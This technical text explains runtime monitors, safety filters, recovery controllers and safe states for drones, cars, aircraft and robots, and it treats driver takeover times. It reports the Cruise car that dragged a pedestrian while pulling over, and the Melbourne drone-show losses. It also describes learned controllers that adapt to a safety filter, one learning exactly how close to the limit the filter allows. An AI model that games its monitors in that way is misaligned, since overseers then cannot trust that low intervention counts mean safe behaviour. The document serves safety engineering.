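Computer security researchers have studied more generally which rules a monitor can enforce, given what it may do to a program's actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a report that became a journal article in 2005, treats a program as a source of actions that pass through the monitor one by one. The weakest monitor can only halt the program. Others can also suppress single actions or insert new ones, and an "edit automaton" can do all three. The monitor's output must obey the rule, and a sequence that already obeyed the rule must keep its meaning.

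The result depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. If the monitor must pass on each action of a lawful sequence before it examines the next, and the program may attempt any action, all four kinds of monitor can enforce exactly the same rules. These are the safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening and which no later action can repair once broken. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that a program can break temporarily and then satisfy again. It cannot pass the offending action, because the program might stop there, and it cannot change the action, because it might be altering a sequence that later actions would have made lawful.

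The ability to suppress or insert actions does matter if the monitor may produce a different sequence with the same meaning. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a system that requires an authenticated login, where an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A monitor that can suppress actions drops the unauthenticated login and waits for an authenticated one, but a monitor that can only halt the system has no correct response. Insertion helps with a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. Showing a ticket twice is harmless, so the monitor inserts the action of showing a ticket whenever someone boards without having done so.

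An edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished sequence of actions. It holds back actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate edit automata with a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for the same number.

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried as an exercise to prove that the general theorem would produce the monitor in the market example. They failed because the two monitors behave differently. Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses, pays for two apples and takes two. The monitor drawn for the example issues a warning and lets the purchase of two apples through. The monitor built by the theorem's method outputs nothing, because it releases only the longest lawful beginning of a sequence, and this sequence has none. From the written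 description, they expected a third result, in which the browsing also goes through.

The two monitors produce essentially the same output when the input sequence is lawful. For unlawful sequences, the definition of enforcement requires almost nothing except that the output be lawful, and an empty output is lawful. A proof that a monitor enforces a rule therefore does not establish what the system does after an error. A drone could hover, land or fly home and still satisfy a rule against leaving an area, but the consequences would be very different, so the designer has to specify and justify the response as well as the rule.

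Physical systems fit this theory imperfectly because they keep moving while the monitor waits. A monitor cannot hold back ten seconds of a car's steering commands and then release them together, because the car will have moved and the commands will no longer suit the road. An aircraft also keeps moving after its control program is halted. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor in a real-time system may not have time to finish its computation. They recommend the strict reading whenever a delay would change an action's meaning, and delaying a vehicle's commands almost always would.

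That leaves mainly rules that something must never happen. A monitor cannot wait to see whether a drone will eventually land, but it can enforce a related rule that the battery never falls below the charge needed for landing. Another gap in the theory is that its monitors act only when the program submits an action. If a flight controller crashes and sends nothing, the monitor has nothing to edit, but the drone still needs a command.

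### Geofences and mission plans

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, addresses both wrong commands and missing ones. Its example is a drone that must stay inside a rectangular geofence. A "logical enforcer" checks each movement command. It intervenes if the drone is too close to a side of the rectangle, meaning no farther away than the distance it could drift outward after being redirected plus the distance it can travel in one update period. The enforcer then replaces the requested heading with one from a range prepared for that side.

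Unlike a safety filter, this enforcer may choose any safe command, not just the one closest to the original. That makes the choice easier to verify, but the drone may turn away from the fence more sharply than it needs to.

A "temporal enforcer" deals with late commands. The operating system gives each control task a fixed budget of processor time and reserves a small part of it. If the task uses up the unreserved part without finishing, the enforcer uses the reserved time to send a simple safe command, such as one to hover. The late command may still arrive, based on outdated sensor readings, and the designer has to decide for each application whether to use it.

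De Niza and colleagues tested this indoors on a small Parrot drone, using six motion-capture cameras to locate it. A person with a game controller stood in for the unpredictable primary controller. The safety check itself sometimes ran late, because the logical enforcer relied on a general-purpose logic solver and the researchers could not guarantee a maximum time for its answers. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover and kept it inside the fence. Designers who add a sophisticated check should therefore plan for it to be late. The researchers don't say how many flights they made, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate.

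A monitor can also refuse a plan before the machine starts carrying it out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for unmanned aircraft, with a monitor at each level of the flight software. The lowest monitor keeps the aircraft stable, and the next checks the commands that steer it towards its waypoints. Above them, one monitor checks that the waypoints are safe, and another checks the tasks that the mission planner assigns. Such software could refuse a route with a waypoint in a no-fly zone long before the drone got near the zone. Refusing a plan while the drone is on the ground only delays the flight, but a drone in the air needs somewhere else to go, so each level also has a backup controller.

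### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

A plan can fail even if each of its commands is safe. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They injected faults into the high-level commands, so the planner might skip a checkpoint, cut through a restricted area or take a route that used up the fuel. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

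They ran each method 108 times with the same faults.

| Method | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Switching on driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Checking the mission's current state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicting driving safety and mission | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The monitor for driving safety detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor in the third row detected mission faults in 41% of runs and intervened about 30 times per run, but it completed no more missions than having no monitor. By the time a fault was visible in the current state, it was usually too late to save the mission by rejecting the command. The predictive monitor completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight,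 so looking beyond four steps added little.

In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri replaced the rule-based planner with a neural network trained for highway driving. The network completed 28% of missions alone and 75% with the mission monitor.

The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands on runs without faults, depending on how many steps it looked ahead. The rate rose to 11% at six steps and fell to 2% at eight, probably by chance. There were probably only six runs for each setting, since every mission success rate in that test is a multiple of one sixth.

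In all 30 of the unsuccessful runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor rejected commands and started the fallback, but the fallback was not enough. They classify 24 of the 30 as failures of driving safety, not just missed checkpoints, and 21 happened in dense traffic. They conclude that the main limit was the fallback's ability to recover, though in nine of the runs the monitor also detected the fault late or not at all. They do not give a rate of driving-safety failures for each method, so it is unclear from the experiment whether rejecting commands made the driving safer or more dangerous.

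### When refusing a command is unsafe

Rejecting a command may leave the previous one in force, as with the drone. If a car is in a bend and the monitor rejects the command to straighten the wheels, the car keeps turning and leaves the road on the inside. Substituting a zero command is not generally safer, since zero thrust makes a multicopter fall. For each command that the monitor may reject, the safety case should therefore state what the actuators will do next and how long that will remain safe.

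Rejecting a command can also be more dangerous than executing it. Suppose a monitor checks only that a car stays in its lane, and the primary controller swerves over the line to avoid a pedestrian. Blocking the swerve causes a collision. A safety filter may not prevent the collision either, because the nearest command that keeps the car in its lane is a smaller swerve, which may still hit the pedestrian. Hobbs and colleagues use "innocuity" for the requirement that an intervention must not cause unacceptable harm elsewhere in the system. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling. The car's filter needs a constraint for avoiding pedestrians as well as one for staying in the lane, and the two may conflict.

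A primary controller that does not account for the monitor may keep repeating an unsafe command, as happened in earlier studies cited by *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). For example, if a drone's goal is directly behind a wide wall, the controller may keep commanding it forward while the filter keeps removing the forward motion, so the drone hovers in front of the wall until its battery runs low. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites research on similar behaviour, including filters that create unintended resting points or send a system round in endless loops. This can happen even when every correction is right, so a monitor should also count its interventions, or measure how long they last, and move to a stronger recovery action when the controller makes no progress. The same applies to monitoring a software agent that keeps retrying a blocked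 tool call.

Developers can reduce the repetition by training a learned controller with the filter in place. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, and the filter can correct each action before the machine carries it out. The controller in *Turning Safety into Competence* trains and operates with the same filter and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) uses a similar scheme but adds no penalty for unsafe behaviour to the reward, so the controller adapts to the filter only through the filter's changes to its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives a proof that a controller trained this way can still learn the best behaviour that the safety constraint allows.

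The drawback of training with the filter is that the controller may come to rely on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller trained this way may perform badly without the filter. If the filter always brakes in time, training does little to teach the controller to brake. A low number of interventions is then poor evidence that the controller drives well, because it may only have learned exactly how close to the limit the filter lets it go. If the filter fails, the controller may send the commands that the filter used to stop. To claim that the controller offers some protection of its own, a developer has to test it in simulation with the filter switched off and repeat the test whenever a change to the filter leads to retraining.

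## Forcing the system into a safe state

A safety filter relies on the primary controller to supply usable commands most of the time. If that controller has crashed, or keeps steering a drone towards a wall, the monitor can ignore its commands and let a recovery controller take the machine to a state where it can safely stay. This usually disrupts the mission more than correcting a command would, but safety no longer depends on what the primary controller does.

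### Switching to the recovery controller

For a stored safe region, the switching rule of Hobbs and colleagues has two cases:

$$u_{\mathrm{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\mathrm{b}} & \text{if } h(x) \le \varepsilon \\ u_{\mathrm{des}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\mathrm{b}}$ is the recovery controller's command, $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and $\varepsilon$ is a positive margin. The recovery controller engages when $h(x) \le \varepsilon$. Condition 23 in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues mistakenly reverses this inequality, as $h(x) \ge \varepsilon$, although the text beside it describes a recovery controller that engages near the boundary.

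For the drone in the earlier examples, flying at 12 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², $h = 2ad - v^2$ becomes $8d - 144$. A margin of 48 m²/s² covers the half second of latency, because $h$ falls to 48 at the 24 m trigger distance. With the inequality as printed, the recovery controller would brake the drone beyond 24 m and return control to the neural network inside that distance.

Condition 24, the version for simulated recoveries, has the same problem. It is true when a recovery would succeed, which is exactly when the primary controller can keep control. The two algorithms later in the tutorial correctly send $u_{\mathrm{b}}$ only when the primary controller's command would lead to an unsafe state.

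Hobbs and colleagues call the verified region where a simulated recovery must end the backup set, $C_b$. If $\phi(t;x)$ is the state that the recovery controller reaches $t$ seconds after it takes over in state $x$, the safe set is

$$C_S = \{x : \phi(t;x) \in C_A \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi(T;x) \in C_b\}$$

Without the second condition, a simulation could end just before a crash and still count as safe.

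The length of the simulation, $T$, also limits what the machine may do. Suppose the drone's backup set consists of hovering in clear space, and latency is negligible. The recovery controller can bring the drone to a hover within two seconds only from 8 m/s or less, so a monitor that simulates two seconds ahead would reject any faster flight, even a kilometre from the nearest obstacle. The designer can simulate further ahead, but this takes more computing and makes the prediction less accurate. The designer can also enlarge the backup set to include slow flight with room to stop, but this requires proving more in advance.

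Recovery controllers are often very simple. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has only one manoeuvre, which includes a pull-up at five times the force of gravity and is the one that saved the student pilot. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. Developers can verify a list this short before the aircraft flies. Hobbs and colleagues also say that people trust a manoeuvre more readily if it matches their training.

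A recovery controller may perform worse than the primary controller, but it must be as trustworthy as the job requires. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components that bound a complex function must meet the assurance level the function would have needed. The recovery controller may climb slowly and abandon the delivery, for example, but a faster climb would not make up for a lack of verification. Designers must also decide whether the recovery controller, once in control, stays there until a separate release condition is met.

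### Safe states for different machines

What counts as a safe state depends on what the machine can do without help from its primary controller.

| Machine | Typical safe state | What it needs to stay there |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stopped, preferably out of traffic | Brakes, and other drivers who avoid it |
| Multicopter | Hovering in clear space | Motors, battery charge, a position estimate and tolerable wind |
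| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling in reserved airspace | Thrust, working controls and fuel |
| Spacecraft near another | An orbit that keeps its distance | Occasional corrections |
| Robot arm | Stopped, with or without motor power | Mechanical brakes or powered motors |

Hobbs and colleagues point out that many such states form a region with no volume, so the slightest disturbance pushes the machine out. For example, a gust moves a hovering drone away from exactly zero speed. The recovery controller therefore has to bring the machine to the safe state and return it there after a disturbance, or the developer has to show that a larger region around the state is safe.

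An aeroplane flying at 30 m/s in a steady 30-degree bank completes a circle about 320 m across every 33 seconds. In a 10 m/s wind, the circle drifts about 330 m downwind on each turn. The recovery controller has to vary the bank to stay over the same ground, and it needs a working position sensor to do so. If the satellite receiver has failed, the aircraft can still circle, but it may drift out of its reserved airspace.

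Hobbs and colleagues derive two kinds of safe state for a small spacecraft near a target in a circular orbit. The spacecraft can keep a fixed distance directly ahead of or behind the target, or it can coast around the target on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Neither uses fuel in their model. The ellipse is safe if half its width is at least the required separation. A circuit takes about 102 minutes at the orbital rate in one of their simulations. At that rate, a speed error of 1 cm/s along the direction of the orbit would shift the ellipse by about 180 m per circuit, so the spacecraft needs some control to stay on it.

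IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories for industrial machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators immediately. A category 1 stop uses that power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

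A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, since it works even if the motor controller is faulty. But a fast, heavy arm may leave its planned path as it stops, an arm without mechanical brakes may sag onto whatever is beneath it, and a robot balancing on two legs will usually fall. A category 1 stop avoids the uncontrolled stop if the motor controller still works. A category 2 stop makes it easy to resume work and lets the motors hold a load, but the monitor has to keep checking that the arm is not moving.

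### Machines that can stop and machines that must keep working

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by shutting down into a harmless state, as a factory press usually can. A machine is fail-operational if some of its functions have to continue after a fault, as an aircraft's do in flight. A fail-operational machine needs a recovery controller with its own working sensors, power and actuators, and engineers have to show in the safety case that the original fault cannot disable those too.

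A car lies between the two. It can stop, but it needs steering, brakes and some knowledge of the road until it does. A car at walking pace in a car park may need these for a second. On a motorway with no hard shoulder, it may need them for several minutes, until it reaches an exit.

Developers of automated cars call the safe state a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that the term means only a "stable stopped" condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be minimal, and J3016 excludes safety from its scope. A developer who shows that a car reaches a minimal risk condition therefore still has to argue that it has stopped somewhere acceptable.

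The best place to stop is often the hardest to reach. Cruise (2024), General Motors' former robotaxi company, published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that lists how Cruise's cars responded as they became less able to drive.

| Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with tighter limits if needed, then return for repair |
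| Fault that degrades driving | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, then stop |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The less a car can still do, the worse the stopping place its software will allow. This is sensible as long as the software has accurate information about the car's remaining abilities and its surroundings.

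### Ending the flight deliberately

Some faults leave an aircraft with no safe way to keep flying. Flight termination deliberately ends the flight, and may destroy the aircraft, to protect people on the ground or in other aircraft. The monitor chooses between flight termination and an ordinary landing by ranking them.

PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* describes a simple way to force a drone into a safe state. The autopilot turns off all its controllers and sets every output to a preset value, which can stop the motors, open a parachute or inflate an airbag. The autopilot cannot reverse this in the air, and the operator has to restart the drone before it can fly again. All the outputs change together, so a designer cannot use this function to stop the propellers first and open the parachute a second later. If the drone tips over during take-off, PX4 stops the motors but does not open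 the parachute.

PX4's termination function depends on the autopilot, so the parachute stays closed if the autopilot crashes completely or loses power. An external device can detect the failure and send PX4 a trigger signal, but PX4 still has to act on it. A safety case that relies on termination after an autopilot crash therefore needs a separate device with its own power supply and connection to the parachute.

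The German Aerospace Center (DLR) planned a whole cargo operation around flight termination in its Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy) project, which also produced the geofence study described earlier. DLR's *Realisation of a prototype* explains that if the aircraft is kept over sparsely populated land, a crash may become an economic risk, which the operator can consider separately from operational safety. The safety case then needs less evidence that the aircraft will keep flying and more evidence about where it will come down.

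The demonstrator is a 450 kg gyrocopter, based on a commercial model and built to demonstrate the transport of up to 200 kg of cargo. DLR's aims for the project include an automatic safety monitor and safe termination of the flight. In DLR's *National Experimental Test Center for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), Sven Lorenz, who led the construction and trials, calls gyrocopters "inherently safe". In flight, the air flowing through a gyrocopter's rotor keeps it turning without the engine, so it still provides lift if the engine stops.

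The aircraft then descends instead of dropping, but it also travels further. If we assume it glides four metres forward for every metre it descends, it could travel 600 m after a termination at 150 m, and further with a tailwind. The monitor has to act at least that far from the nearest village. Even then, the argument depends on the map being right, and a hiker or a car on a country road could still be in the landing area.

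DLR continued the work from 2022 to 2024. *Unmanned Cargo Transport According to SORA* (2025) reports that real flights validated the project's procedures and safety concepts, but lists limited parachute options and missing standards for risk mitigation among the main difficulties. SORA is a method for assessing the risk of a particular drone operation. A European specification for means to terminate flight, in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, addresses some of the gap in standards. It covers activation, descent, the effects of the impact, and ground and flight tests.

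### The Melbourne drone show

On 14 July 2023 an operator launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

Ten seconds after the pilot gave the launch command, the ground station displayed a wind speed of 8 m/s, the manufacturer's limit for the drones. Ten seconds later it displayed 9.9 m/s, and 85 drones were showing errors. The two crew members did not know that the screen displayed the wind speed, and the software had no wind alarm. Fifty-six seconds after the launch command, the swarm began to move from the wharf towards the show area over the harbour, where the wind reached 18.5 m/s.

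The pilot then commanded the swarm to loiter, which for these drones means holding their position and height. The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached every drone that was still connected. About a minute later, the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 drones, most of which came down in the harbour.

A multicopter has to tilt into the wind to hold its position. The flight logs recorded tilts of up to 53 degrees at full throttle. At that angle only about 60% of the thrust acts upwards, so a drone needs about 1.7 times its normal hovering thrust to maintain its height. The manufacturer concluded that the motors could not provide enough lift, and the drones sank while still trying to hover.

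The report's summary attributes most of the losses to failsafe modes, but its detailed findings suggest that hovering caused most of them. The ground station's screen recording shows that most drones were still hovering in loiter mode when the station lost contact with them. The tilt and throttle figures come from the logs of drones that stayed out of the water, while the recording also includes drones that sank.

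By then the alternatives were poor. The landing mode would have put the drones straight down into the harbour, and they could not float. The return mode flew each drone back to the launch site, but they had no sensors for avoiding each other, so recalling them all at once would probably have caused many collisions.

The strong wind was a common cause that could defeat both the hover and the final protection for the public, an exclusion zone around the geofence. The operator kept this zone because a drone that left the geofence and did not return would shut down its motors and fall. The method for sizing the zone assumed that the wind stayed within the drones' limit. The zone was 47 to 54 m wide, but the ATSB calculated that at twice the wind limit it would have needed to be more than 100 m. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, and there was a public jetty 62 m from the show area.

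The displayed wind speed was above the limit for 36 seconds while the swarm was still at the launch area. A monitor that compared the wind speed with the limit could have commanded a landing then. Some drones might have collided on the way down because they were hovering in ten layers, but most would have been above the wharf.

### The San Francisco pullover

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

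Cruise's published analysis traces this to an error about which part of the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked nearby objects detected only her raised leg, and the software concluded that the collision was on the car's side. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, after this kind of side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the spot.

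Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out a planned recovery action in a situation where that action was wrong. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, when a different check detected that one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Without that check, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet.

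Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. They connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact and had evidence of a serious collision, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the company to clear traffic lanes quickly.

Pulling over reduces the risk that another vehicle will hit the stopped car or that the car will block an ambulance. Waiting a few seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit would have increased these risks little, whereas moving could immediately injure someone under the car. The comparison would be closer on a motorway. Koopman recommends that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, be unambiguous before the car moves.

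Both accounts rely on material from investigators the company hired, and parts of the technical analysis are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume the analysis gives the most favourable picture possible. Yet according to that analysis, an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Checking a proposed safe state

A designer first has to establish that the machine can reach the safe state from its current state. Its ability to do so can change during normal operation, before anything has failed. For example, the F-16's ground-collision system must not start its pull-up when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and it must alert the pilot so that they know the protection is missing before they need it. A robot's normally safe stopping manoeuvre may become dangerous when the robot is physically connected to another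 machine, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a separate monitor for such conditions.

If no recovery is available in a given situation, Nagarajan and colleagues require the designer to add one or to rule out operation in that situation. Drone show software, for example, could prevent the launch when the measured wind is too high. The Melbourne operator now flies a single drone before each show to measure the wind in the show area.

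The machine must also be able to hold the safe state under the conditions that make recovery necessary. A drone that can hover on a calm day may be unable to hover in the wind that blew it off course. The developer should test the hover in the strongest wind in which the drone is allowed to fly, with the heaviest permitted load and a partly drained battery, and record how much thrust is left.

A safe state can be safe for only a limited time. The Melbourne drones could hover for at most about 26 minutes on a full battery. A hover that began ten minutes into the flight could have lasted no more than 16 minutes, and less in wind. The monitor must therefore trigger a further action while the battery still holds enough charge to land. A car's own equipment would let it stay parked for days, but if it is blocking a lane or a fire station, the risk to other road users grows with time.

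Finally, someone has to retrieve the machine. All of Cruise's roadside and in-lane stops ended with a field team collecting the car. In San Francisco, the first support staff arrived 10 to 15 minutes after the crash. Before they arrived, firefighters had asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian, so someone had to be able to hold the car in place as well as move it. In Melbourne, divers recovered 236 of the 427 sunken drones.

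Robots can be hard to release because they may stop in the middle of a task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state where it cannot continue its original plan. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps that person trapped. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, therefore requires that people be able to move the robot's joints without motor power in an emergency. Anyone who works near the robot has to know how to do this, and someone other than the trapped person has to be close enough to help.

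## Returning control to a human operator

The main reason to involve human operators is that they can often understand a situation that software misreads, as Cruise's software did in San Francisco. But they take time to respond, so something has to keep the machine safe until they do.

### Four ways to involve a person

A warning only informs the operator. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes a NASA drone with an onboard monitor that reports hazards and its own actions to the remote pilot. One component, Safeguard, continuously predicts where the drone would come down if it lost all power. As the predicted path nears a boundary, Safeguard issues a warning, which the user can set to come earlier. It also issues a critical warning, timed so that ending the flight at that point would still keep the drone inside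 the boundary.

When an autonomous system requests advice, a person answers its question and the primary controller stays in charge. Waymo's robotaxis work this way. The company's "fleet response" agents answer questions from the car's software about particular situations, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains.

A timed takeover request gives the person a deadline for taking control, and the automation keeps driving until then. In an immediate disconnection, the automation stops driving when the alert sounds.

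Uber's test cars returned control to the operator in two ways, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If a car was about to leave its mapped area, it alerted the operator. If the operator did not take over, the car sounded a second alert and gradually slowed. After a sudden fault, such as a problem with data recording, the car alerted the operator only as the automation disengaged.

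| Form | Who controls the machine meanwhile | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Primary controller | The danger continues |
| Request for advice | Primary controller, often while stopped | The machine keeps waiting |
| Timed takeover request | Automation, until the deadline | An automatic recovery action starts |
| Immediate disconnection | Nobody | The machine is uncontrolled |

Only the timed takeover request includes a recovery that works without a person. A designer can add this kind of recovery to a warning or a request for advice by setting a time limit for the answer. Immediate disconnection is acceptable only if the person is already watching and ready to act, or if the machine is harmless when nobody controls it.

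The NASA drone's monitor uses a table of 16 combinations of how likely the drone is to lose control and how likely a crash would be to hurt someone. It refers the decision to the operator in only one of them, when the chance of losing control is below 1% but a crash would probably cause a casualty. The operator probably has time to think in that case. If losing control becomes more likely, the monitor automatically lands the drone or sends it to a landing site.

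### What a person has to do before taking over

A driver who is reading a phone when the car requests a takeover has to notice the alert, look up and understand the traffic, decide whether to brake or steer, and then put the phone down and take hold of the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request.

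The automation can help at each stage. A sound or vibration alerts a driver who is not looking at the dashboard. If the car holds its lane and a steady speed, the scene changes less while the driver is trying to understand it. Slowing down gives the driver more time to decide. The automation should also keep control until it confirms that the driver is holding the wheel, or there may be a moment when neither is steering.

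Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert, or from the event that requires a response, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. One common criterion for the start of steering or braking is a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or 10% travel of the brake pedal. Takeover time therefore excludes the several seconds the car may still need to stop.

### How long drivers take

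Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

To find out what causes these differences, Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study.

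| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, not alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free, not no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, not the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request, not a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five or fewer studies each. A separate statistical model combines the effects and predicts an average of 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover with an audible request, when the driver is doing a visual task without a handheld device and no other traffic affects the response. Holding a device multiplies this time by about 1.26, and having to consider other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so the prediction with both is about 3.3 seconds.

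*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies drivers' activities by their visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. In their model, Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect on takeover time only for visual tasks and handheld devices. They recommend banning handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

A designer cannot use 2.72 seconds as the time limit, because about half of drivers in a typical experiment take longer than the middle value, and the slowest take much longer. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report does not solve this problem, because it measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions rather than how much individual drivers differ.

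Suppose that drivers' takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail of high values. Half of drivers would respond within 2.7 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.8 seconds, one in 100 more than 8 seconds, and about one in 370 more than 10 seconds. Such a distribution does not account for drivers who might not respond at all, such as those who are asleep.

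The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, where the lack of real danger may make people slower. But 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, and practice makes people faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a generally safe time limit.

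### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers tend to respond sooner when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers may use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control. Some brake or steer dangerously hard when they have very little time.

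A short takeover time can be a sign of an emergency that the automation should have avoided. Researchers can judge the quality of a takeover by measuring how close the car came to a collision and how hard the driver braked or swerved.

In an earlier review of 11 studies, Radlmayr and Bengler found that longer time limits led to slower but better takeovers. They considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. In another review, Walch and colleagues suggested that 10 seconds was adequate, but noted that this depends on the driver and the situation. Liang (2025) also credits Zhang and colleagues with finding that longer limits led to better takeovers, but their meta-analysis measured only takeover time.

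### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver may do other things but has to take over when the car issues a request, called a transition demand.

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Display the request and add a sound or vibration; suspend other activities on its built-in screens; keep driving |
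| By 4 s | Escalate the request, with a vibration or similar physical warning if the car is moving |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| After stopping | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay still until someone moves the car manually |

During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It must choose the stopping place that best reduces risk under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can still take over before the car stops. If the system or the car has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

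When a car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car covers 361 m during the 10-second wait and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it must make the request at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 201 m.

At 130 km/h, the car would reach a stopped vehicle 200 m ahead in 5.5 seconds, so it cannot wait 10 seconds for the driver to take over. The regulation requires the automation itself to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It also allows the system to keep control during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of a collision has passed. The automation remains responsible for emergencies, and the driver takes over when it cannot continue the trip.

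The regulation also requires the car to check that a driver is available. It must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It can count the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it requests a takeover if the driver does not react within 15 seconds.

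Even with these checks, the car can keep driving for a long time after the driver loses consciousness. In the slowest case, the rules allow 30 seconds for the signs of availability to expire, 15 seconds of warning and at least 10 seconds of waiting after the request. The car could drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop. This is safe only if the automation can still drive, so it makes sense that the rules treat severe failures differently.

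During a takeover request, the driver can switch the system off by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override the automation. Otherwise, before the system switches off, the car must detect that the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is paying attention, for instance by looking at the road or the mirrors. This reduces the risk of handing the car to someone who has grabbed the wheel without understanding the situation.

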